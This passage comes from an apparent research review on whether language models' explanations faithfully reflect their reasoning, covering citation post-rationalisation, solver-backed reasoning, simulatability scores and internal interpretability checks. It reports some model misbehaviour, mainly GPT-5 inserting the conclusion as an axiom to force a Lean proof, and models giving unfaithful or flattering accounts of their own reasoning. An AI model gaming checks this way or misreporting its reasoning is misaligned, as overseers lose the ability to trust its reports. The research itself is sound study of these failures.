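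Separate algorithms that actually query the model on many altered records did better. At the level of whole fields, their counterfactuals reversed the answer 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 63% to 81% for the models' own. Part of this advantage is built in, since the algorithms keep altering a record until the answer changes. They also require a lot of computation. Teofili and colleagues reduced it by a factor of ten or more, with little loss of quality, by searching first among the features the model had named. The models' scores therefore contain some information about which features matter, but this is a weak test because, for whole fields, the search starts with half of them.

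### Citations

A citation is also a structured explanation, because it links a statement to a document that readers take to be the statement's source. Models usually produce citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents and the model uses them to answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The system must have retrieved the document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. A reader who opens the document can check only whether it supports the statement. Suppose a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that supports this. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as if the model had used the document. Wallat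 and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

To look for it, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model built for RAG, had supported with a citation. They added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Their abstract presents the 57% as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, but it measures how often the model cited the altered document when it repeated the planted phrase. The rate of unfaithful citations in normal use could be very different.

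Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because they had been cited, so counting any citation of them gave a rate of 100% even without planting. Without that control, the 79% to 90% rate after planting would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. For uncited passages the control rate is zero, so the raw figure needs no correction.

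In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available. This happened for about 14% of cited sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other groups had trained three search agents from the same model, with rewards for correct answers. These agents did no better, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit from the training is still possible.

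Khan and Bhuyan admit another way to read these results. The planted words are in the passage, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing the cartoon could count as following instructions. The model's switch to citing the cartoon also shows that four words can attract a citation, but the model may still have relied on the Ledger article when it first cited that article.

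Evidence from inside a model makes post-rationalisation more credible. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied internal values between the two runs to see which affected the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not a main influence. When they amplified the components involved by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering are therefore partly separate processes, at least in this small model.

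### Explanations that a computer executes

All the formats so far let the model produce its answer in one way and explain it in another. Some systems prevent this by computing the answer from the explanation. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate the question into a chain of symbolic steps, from which a deterministic solver computed the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) applied a similar design to logic problems and added a final stage that translates the solver's result back into words.

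In the bathroom problem, such a model might write (10 × 6 / 12) × (20 × 6 / 12), and a calculator would return 50 square feet. Because the calculator evaluates exactly that expression, the system can't have reached 50 by taking a quarter of 200 instead.

The guarantee covers only the link from the program to the solver's result, not the translation of the question into a program, where the model may misread the problem, or any later rewording of the result. *Logic-LM* promises faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", which is a slightly different sense of "faithful". A program that leaves out the conversion to feet is a bad translation of the question but still a true account of the calculation. It does not explain why the model wrote that program. A University of Pennsylvania summary of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists the interpretability of the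 translation stage as an open challenge.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) examined the translation step with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 logic problems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and then tried to prove or refute a conclusion. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, or axioms, but it can't check that the axioms match the English. A model could therefore "prove" any conclusion by adding it to the axioms.

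When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they rarely forced a proof and usually reported failure instead. Kim and colleagues then separated the two steps and told the models not to change the finished translation while writing the proof. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the translation before and after the proof step reveals these additions immediately. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered its translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which this comparison cannot detect.

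One problem required a rule connecting a victory at a place with a victory at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated a premise about the place as if it were about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", which was more honest but didn't come from the proof. The models in this experiment reported their own answers. An answer is guaranteed to match the program only if the software takes it directly from the solver.

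### More faithful, or easier to test?

None of these experiments compared prose and a constrained format directly by applying the same check to explanations of the same answers. If a fixed format made models describe themselves more accurately, some format would probably do well across models and tasks, but Madsen and colleagues found none that did. The evidence better supports the conclusion that structure makes unfaithful explanations easier to catch, partly because structured explanations have less to convey. Siegel and colleagues note that the restricted form of highlights makes them measurable but also limits what they can reveal about a decision. For example, a list of highlighted words that includes "hate" can pass its check without showing how the model interpreted the word.

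Execution is the only kind of structure here that makes an explanation more faithful, because the explanation becomes part of the process that produces the answer. But execution doesn't show why the model wrote that particular program. If a lending model wrote a scoring formula for each applicant and a computer applied it, an auditor could see exactly how the formula led to a refusal. To find out whether the applicant's race had affected the choice of formula, the auditor would still have to change the race in the application and see whether the model wrote a different one.

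## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model's next answers

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer correctly predict a model's answers to related inputs. For example, an auditor can't rerun a lending model with every change that might matter, so they would like to use its explanations to predict its decisions on other applicants. If an explanation attributes a refusal to low income, the auditor will expect the model to accept the same applicant with a higher income. Researchers use simulatability to test faithfulness because someone who has read a true account of one decision should predict related decisions better than someone who has not.

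### Predictions by people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests with 32 trained undergraduates. The students predicted how small classifiers would label film reviews or income records, first without explanations and then with explanations from one of five algorithms. The classifiers were right and wrong equally often on the test items, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label. Only two algorithms clearly helped. LIME raised the students' accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points, and an algorithm that compared each input with a similar known case raised their accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

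An explanation can also give away the answer it explains, in which case a correct prediction shows very little. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected their scores for this. Another solution is to ask about a different input, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) did in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* with free-form explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability and measure it by precision:

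precision = predictions that match the model's answer / all predictions the explanation supports

The test leaves out follow-up questions that the explanation doesn't settle. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's precision was 81% for chains of thought and 84% for post-hoc explanations, where random guessing would score about 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

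However, precision is measured without a control, and a reader might have predicted many of the answers from the original question and answer alone. Some follow-up questions are also poor tests of the explanation because they depend on facts it doesn't mention. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. If the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to guess the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

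### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues designed their test around both problems. In their opening example, a model assesses heart disease in two patients whose records differ only in age, and gives different answers. An observer can predict the change if the model's explanation of its first answer mentions the influence of age, but will expect the same answer for both patients if the explanation mentions only chest pain and cholesterol.

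They took the follow-up questions from existing data. Six of their datasets are tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. They sorted numbers such as age into bands, then paired each record with others that differed from it in at most two features, making sure the true labels were mixed. A seventh dataset contains generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

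Five language models acted as observers, or predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each predictor saw the original question, the tested model's answer and the follow-up question, and predicted the next answer. It then predicted again with the explanation added. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) compares the two accuracies:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

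For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. This 9.55-point gain is 34.7% of the 27.5 points that separated the predictors from perfect accuracy. A score of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

The 18 tested models were six from the Qwen 3 family, four from Gemma 3, three each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and two from Gemini 3. All had positive scores, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%. The model's actual score was 35.6%, so this randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

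NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. An auditor looking for bias can therefore expect explanations to help much less than they do on average.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

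Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. They list rates of highly misleading explanations for ten models, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%.

In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a "principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

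The name "highly misleading" is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before seeing the explanation. If all five were already wrong, the explanation only failed to correct them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a stricter category, calling a chain of thought actively harmful only if the predictor is right without it and wrong with it.

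Mayne and colleagues also found that, in the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes to race, sex or age made almost no difference. They conclude that misleading explanations mostly come from models describing poorly how they use the relevant features, rather than from hidden social bias. Individual cases can still be worrying, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed an income prediction after race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

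### Whether models know themselves

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of who wrote it. Without explanations, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the tested model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 18.2%. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting the predictor's tendency to predict too many changes, which a text might do merely by making the first answer look well founded.

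Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the explainer's own family. The table shows NSG for the leading models in each family, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Family | Own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
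| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The follow-up record showed more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, but all five got GPT-5.2's answer wrong when given Claude's explanation.

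In every family, a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations borrowed from other families, and the statistical intervals for the difference exclude zero. But the borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model that gave the answer. The explanations may still be true, since different models may decide such cases on similar grounds.

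Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this idea as the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can draw on internal information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. A reasoning model could be consulting its reasoning trace when it writes the explanation, but this can't explain all of the advantage, because the Gemma models produce no such trace and still had a small advantage. In their online summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues also mention that a model might have learned facts about its own behaviour during training, without observing its reasoning.

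A more basic limit of the comparison is that the borrowed explanations were other models' accounts of their own decisions. Nobody asked those models to explain the tested model or showed them its answers to other questions. The result shows that explanations are partly specific to the model that wrote them, but an outsider who had studied the tested model's past answers might have explained it just as well.

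*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on data about its own behaviour and on data about the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour in nine evaluations, which covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made their predictions more flattering.

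Similarity between models could also make a model's own explanations appear to have an advantage. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recounts an objection to earlier self-prediction experiments that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. Mayne and colleagues took the substitute explanations only from other model families, so their comparison can't show whether an explanation from a closely related model would have worked equally well. The evidence for self-knowledge is weak, but the gain from reading explanations doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

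### Predictions from different formats

Researchers can use simulatability to compare prose with constrained formats on one scale. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The models wrote some of the explanations, and an algorithm produced the rest by altering the passage to find the most influential sentences or words and inserting them into a fixed template. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

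| Explanation | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template quoting that sentence and its top word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The algorithm's evidence, rewritten fluently by an LLM | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template naming the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

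The rigid template helped predict the models' next answers better than either the fluent rewriting or the models' own post-hoc prose, but only when it quoted a whole sentence. Quoting a single word barely helped, even though the algorithm had identified that word as influential.

Chains of thought may have led partly because of leakage. In one example, the follow-up question is when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage mentions no such office. Much of the benefit also carried over between models. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when used to predict Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 when used to predict those of the other two models.

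The ranking does not hold in other studies either. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation shown to the user, which averaged 135 words, helped predictors more than the 722-word reasoning trace.

### Language models in place of people

Most of these predictions came from language models, which are cheaper than human participants. Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people on their yes-or-no questions. It agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But their participants only had to judge what an explanation logically implied.

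LLM judges matched people much less closely when people had to guess freely. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations raised the accuracy of LLM judges by more, on average about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the LLM judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match half the time.

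The judges' gains may be inflated. The paper reports how often they guessed, which suggests that they could decline, and a judge that guesses more often after reading an explanation will be right more often. A large gain for a language model is also poor evidence that a person would benefit.

NSG also depends on which language model makes the predictions. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The stronger predictor gained less from the explanations, so interpreting an NSG score requires knowing which models made the predictions.

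A predictor may also rely on what it already knows about the subject, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that LLM simulators can bypass explanations. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had an LLM explain classifiers trained on three familiar datasets without querying the classifiers. Its explanations scored 0.74 for faithfulness, compared with 0.5 expected for random ones. The score fell when the researchers retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, which suggests that the LLM was describing the subject rather than the classifiers.

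The control without explanations protects NSG from the simplest version of this problem, since the predictor has the same knowledge with and without them. But an explanation could still lead the predictor to use textbook risk factors that the tested model also follows. Mayne and colleagues found their highest NSG on the diabetes data, one of the three familiar datasets.

### Correct predictions from a wrong account

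An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached them. In the bathroom example, converting to feet and counting tiles always give the same area, so an explanation that gives the wrong method still predicts every answer.

Using real records makes a related error harder to detect. In the breast cancer data, age and menopausal status are correlated. Suppose a model relies on menopausal status but its explanation cites age. A follow-up record of a younger, premenopausal patient changes both features, so the false explanation still predicts the new answer correctly. Changing one feature at a time would expose the error, but it can also produce the medically impossible patients that Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid.

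Training could improve explanations more as predictors of a model's answers than as descriptions of its reasons. Hase and Potts rewarded chains of thought that let another model predict the tested model's answers. This raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of planted hints by 35 points, but raised accuracy on more general follow-up questions by only 2 points. When a chain of thought failed the test, the model rewrote it to say explicitly that the hint had influenced the answer, and was then trained on the new version. A model could learn from this when to say that a hint affected it, which helps a monitor, without getting better at reporting its other reasons.

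A failed prediction can also have several causes. The explanation may be false, the model may have answered at random, or the observer may have drawn the wrong inference from a true explanation. For the auditor, an explanation that predicts well is a good guide to how the model will treat applicants like those already tested. But if it cites postcode when the model relies on race, it will predict well only while applicants' race and postcode follow the usual pattern. If two processes would give the same answers to every question, only evidence from the model's internals can show which one the model used.

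## Testing explanations against the model's internals

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

A trace of the computation showed a different method. One route through the model estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel route worked out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The explanation was right that the model had combined the 6 and the 9, but neither route carried a 1.

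As in the bathroom example, both methods give the same answer, so tests that only compare inputs with outputs can't expose the error. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons processes the result:

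new state = old state + attention output + neuron output

Anyone with the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can record or change its hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a hidden state, such as whether the text is about sport. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. Attribution methods score how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output. Activation patching tests causes more directly. Experimenters run the model on two versions of a question, copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer moves towards the first.

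Lindsey and colleagues combined attribution with interventions. They trained a substitute for part of Claude, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing the matching activity in Claude itself. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so an explanation that mentioned only the route through Texas would be true but incomplete.

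They also used the method on chains of thought. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. In another problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 and for division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the suggested answer, which would have been enough on its own to show that the hint mattered. The graph also showed that the hint worked by supplying a false intermediate result.

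Tracing of this kind is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Scoring thousands of explanations requires a more automated method.

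### Checking the concepts an explanation names

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automated the comparison for self-explanations written after the answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and extracts the concepts that it presents as important.
2. An internal check looks for each concept in the hidden states that produced the answer, or tests whether the concept influenced the answer.
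3. The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts that pass.

If an explanation of how a model classified a contract clause names three concepts and two pass, it scores 0.67.

The second step varies by task. One set of questions requires two linked facts. To name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, for example, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman, the "bridge" between the facts, and then recall that he was Swedish. Bhan and colleagues look for the bridge with a tool called Patchscopes. It copies a hidden state from the original question into a blank in a new prompt, "What is the following? Answer briefly", and the model describes the state in words. The explanation scores 1 if this description contains the bridge it named, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 shows that the bridge is detectable but doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

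The version for classification does test influence. For each concept, Bhan and colleagues average the hidden states of texts that contain it, subtract the average for texts that don't, and so obtain a direction c that represents the concept. They then remove the concept from a hidden state h by degrees:

h ← h − λc, with λ rising from 0 to 1

At each value of λ they record the probability of the model's label and fit a straight line to the results. The slope is the concept's importance, and they set it to zero if it is not statistically significant. (As written, the paper counts positive slopes as important, although removing a concept that supports a label should make the label less probable. This is presumably a slip in the notation. If it isn't, the scores reward the wrong concepts.)

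### Carol Chomsky's father-in-law

In one example, the model had to complete "The father of the spouse of Carol Chomsky is". It correctly answered William Chomsky, but explained that he was the father of her husband, Morris Halle. Her husband was actually Noam Chomsky. When Bhan and colleagues decoded the model's hidden states, several descriptions mentioned Noam Chomsky and none mentioned Halle, so the explanation scored 0.

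They argue that two other kinds of test would pass the explanation. The first is the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, which checks whether an explanation mentions the words that changed an answer. Without "the spouse of", the model answered Harry Abraham Schatz, and inserting those words changed the answer. The explanation as quoted refers to the spouse as "husband", so it passes only if the test accepts synonyms.

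The second kind of test compares attribution scores to see whether the same input words mattered when the model wrote the answer and when it wrote the explanation. Bhan and colleagues didn't calculate these scores for the example, but "father", "spouse", "Carol" and "Chomsky" would probably matter for both, so the explanation would pass this test too. The false part of the explanation is a name that isn't in the question, so a test that scores only the question's words can't check it.

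The example is less convincing as evidence of what the model did use. Bhan and colleagues read the hidden states at the end of the person's name, here the word "Chomsky". The surname alone might call up the famous linguist, even if the model had not worked out whom Carol married. An easy control would be to decode the hidden states at the same word in "The father of Carol Chomsky is", where her husband is irrelevant. If Noam Chomsky still appeared, then finding him in the original example would be little evidence of how the model answered the longer question.

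### Scores by model and task

Bhan and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the average faithfulness of explanations, first for correct answers and then for wrong ones.

| Model | Two linked facts | News topics | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% / 57.6% | 54.6% / 65.1% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% / 55.0% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
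| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% / 60.2% | 74.0% / 72.4% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% / 32.6% | 86.6% / 84.1% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

The first column measures whether a name was detectable and the other two measure influence, so a higher figure for news topics doesn't mean that those explanations are more faithful. Within columns, explanations of correct answers scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. Explanations from larger Gemma models scored higher on linked facts when the answers were correct, but size had no consistent effect on the classification tasks. On a harder set of linked facts, where Gemma 2 27B got 3.4% of the questions right, its explanations scored 27.3% for correct answers and 7.6% for wrong ones.

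Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the true bridge in only 48% to 65% of cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes use shortcuts, going straight from *Persona* to Sweden without Bergman. But Patchscopes may also have missed some bridges. It read a single word of each question at seven layers in the Gemma models. For 15.3% of Gemma 2 27B's correct answers, the explanation named the true bridge but Patchscopes did not find it. Bhan and colleagues label these cases "explainer parrot" because they think the model recited a correct explanation without having reasoned that way. The score cannot distinguish such cases from those where the model used the bridge and Patchscopes missed it.

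They also checked whether the scores were useful. When a model answers wrongly, it probably failed at the first fact if its explanation names the wrong bridge, and at the second if its explanation names the true one. Supplying the true bridge should therefore correct more answers in the first case than in the second, and this difference should be larger where NeuroFaith scored the explanations as faithful. They ran this test and two similar ones on 352 questions with the three Gemma models. NeuroFaith's scores identified the source of the error better than the rival tests did in six of nine comparisons. This is a modest success, and for the 27-billion-parameter model there was only one rival test, because the attribution test required too many resources to run.

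### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) proposes a measure called Causal Faithfulness. Without looking for particular concepts, it compares where in the model the causes of the answer and the causes of the explanation are located.

One of their questions is "What kind of parents make the happiest child?", with "loving couple" among the options. They run the model on this question and on a version with "parents" changed to "action". They then rerun the changed version many times, each time restoring one hidden state from the original run. The effect of the state for token i at layer l is

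effect(i, l) = p(output with that state restored) − p(output without it)

where both probabilities come from the changed question and the output is the one the model originally gave. Doing this for every token and layer produces a grid of effects for the answer. A second grid, averaged over the words of the explanation, shows which states mattered for the explanation. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends on their pattern rather than their size. Suppose that three states have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer. If their effects on the explanation are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the score is 1. If they are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.1.

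Earlier patching experiments corrupted the question with random noise instead of changing a word. Yeo and colleagues found that on one task, this noise made the smallest Gemma chat model give similar probabilities to both possible answers, as if the question had become unreadable. Replacing words avoids this problem, but the replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, and patching can't measure anything before the changed word.

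They tested 100 items per task on the three sizes of Gemma 2. In each cell of the table, the first score is for the base model, which was trained only to continue text, and the second is for the version trained to follow instructions.

| Size | Common-sense questions | Sentence pairs | Illogical statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.11 | −0.06 → 0.44 |
| 9B | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
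| 27B | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

The instruction-trained version scored higher every time. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, which included three worked examples for the base models and none for the others. Among the instruction-trained models, going from 9 to 27 billion parameters improved scores on only one task. Scores also rose with plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, but Yeo and colleagues warn that six models are too few to establish this.

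A high score shows that the same parts of the computation mattered for the answer and the explanation. It doesn't show that the explanation is true, because a model can draw on the same hidden states to answer a question and to write something false about it. In one of the paper's examples, the model was told that two girls were hanging tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and was asked whether it followed that they were in a room with red curtains. It correctly answered no, but wrote that the sentence gave no information about the curtains' colour. The score was 0.74, far above the average for any model in the table. The experimenters had changed only the word "blue", so every effect they measured came from the colour that the explanation claimed was missing.

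### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model's weights, which the previous two methods do not. They take one step from a chain of thought, train the model until it has lost the information in that step, and ask the question again. To limit other damage, they also penalise the model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

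Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It reasons that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and it answers Austin. Tutek and colleagues would make the model unlearn that Dallas is in Texas, then ask again without letting it write any reasoning. If the answer changes, the model relied on something in that step even when it didn't write the step out. They call this parametric faithfulness because it concerns what is stored in the model's parameters, or weights.

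They tried the test on four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning key steps often changed the answer, and the models' new chains of thought supported different answers too. The steps that mattered most were not the ones people found most plausible, so a reader can't identify the important steps just by reading the chain of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava point out that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. This excludes the problems where models most need written reasoning. The test also seems better suited to facts than to calculations. A model may store the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but it probably doesn't store the product of the numbers in a homework problem, so it is less clear what unlearning that product would remove.

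The threshold for faithfulness is also low, because a whole chain of thought counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. A chain with nine invented steps and one real one would pass, and longer chains have more chances to pass.

### Steering explanations towards the evidence

If researchers can detect an unfaithful explanation inside the model, they may also be able to correct it as the model writes. Bhan and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell explanations that NeuroFaith scored 1 from those it scored 0. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, ranged from 61.1% to 74.5% across models and tasks. They then added the direction the probe had learned to the model's hidden states while the model explained its answers to the linked-fact questions.

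Steering made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful. In the Chomsky example, the model named Noam Chomsky as the husband after steering. Steering was much more effective where the true bridge was already detectable but the explanation had left it out. When the answer was also correct, it made 40% to 58% of these explanations faithful. These rates cover only explanations that were initially unfaithful, so they don't include any faithful ones that steering made worse.

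Bhan and colleagues' figures for Gemma 2 27B only partly support their view that faithfulness has a consistent direction in the model's internal space. The direction for news topics resembled the one for contract clauses (a cosine similarity of 0.49), but the direction for linked facts pointed somewhat away from the one for contract clauses (−0.37). A probe trained on linked facts was also poor at detecting unfaithful explanations of contract clauses, with an F1 score of 36.1%.

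*Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) uses attribution scores to guide a model's explanation of its decision. The method scores how much each input token contributed to the decision, then adjusts the model's attention according to those scores as it writes, so that the explanation draws on the evidence behind the decision. The model needs no further training. The paper reports that explanations are often unfaithful without this guidance, and that the guidance makes them significantly more faithful across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

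The approach depends on accurate attribution scores. If the scoring method overrates a word, the guidance will push the explanation towards the wrong evidence and make the mistake look deliberate. Because the approach works on the words of the input, it suits explanations that ignore an influential word, but it would do less for one that makes up a detail, such as the mention of Morris Halle.

### Reading back the explanation

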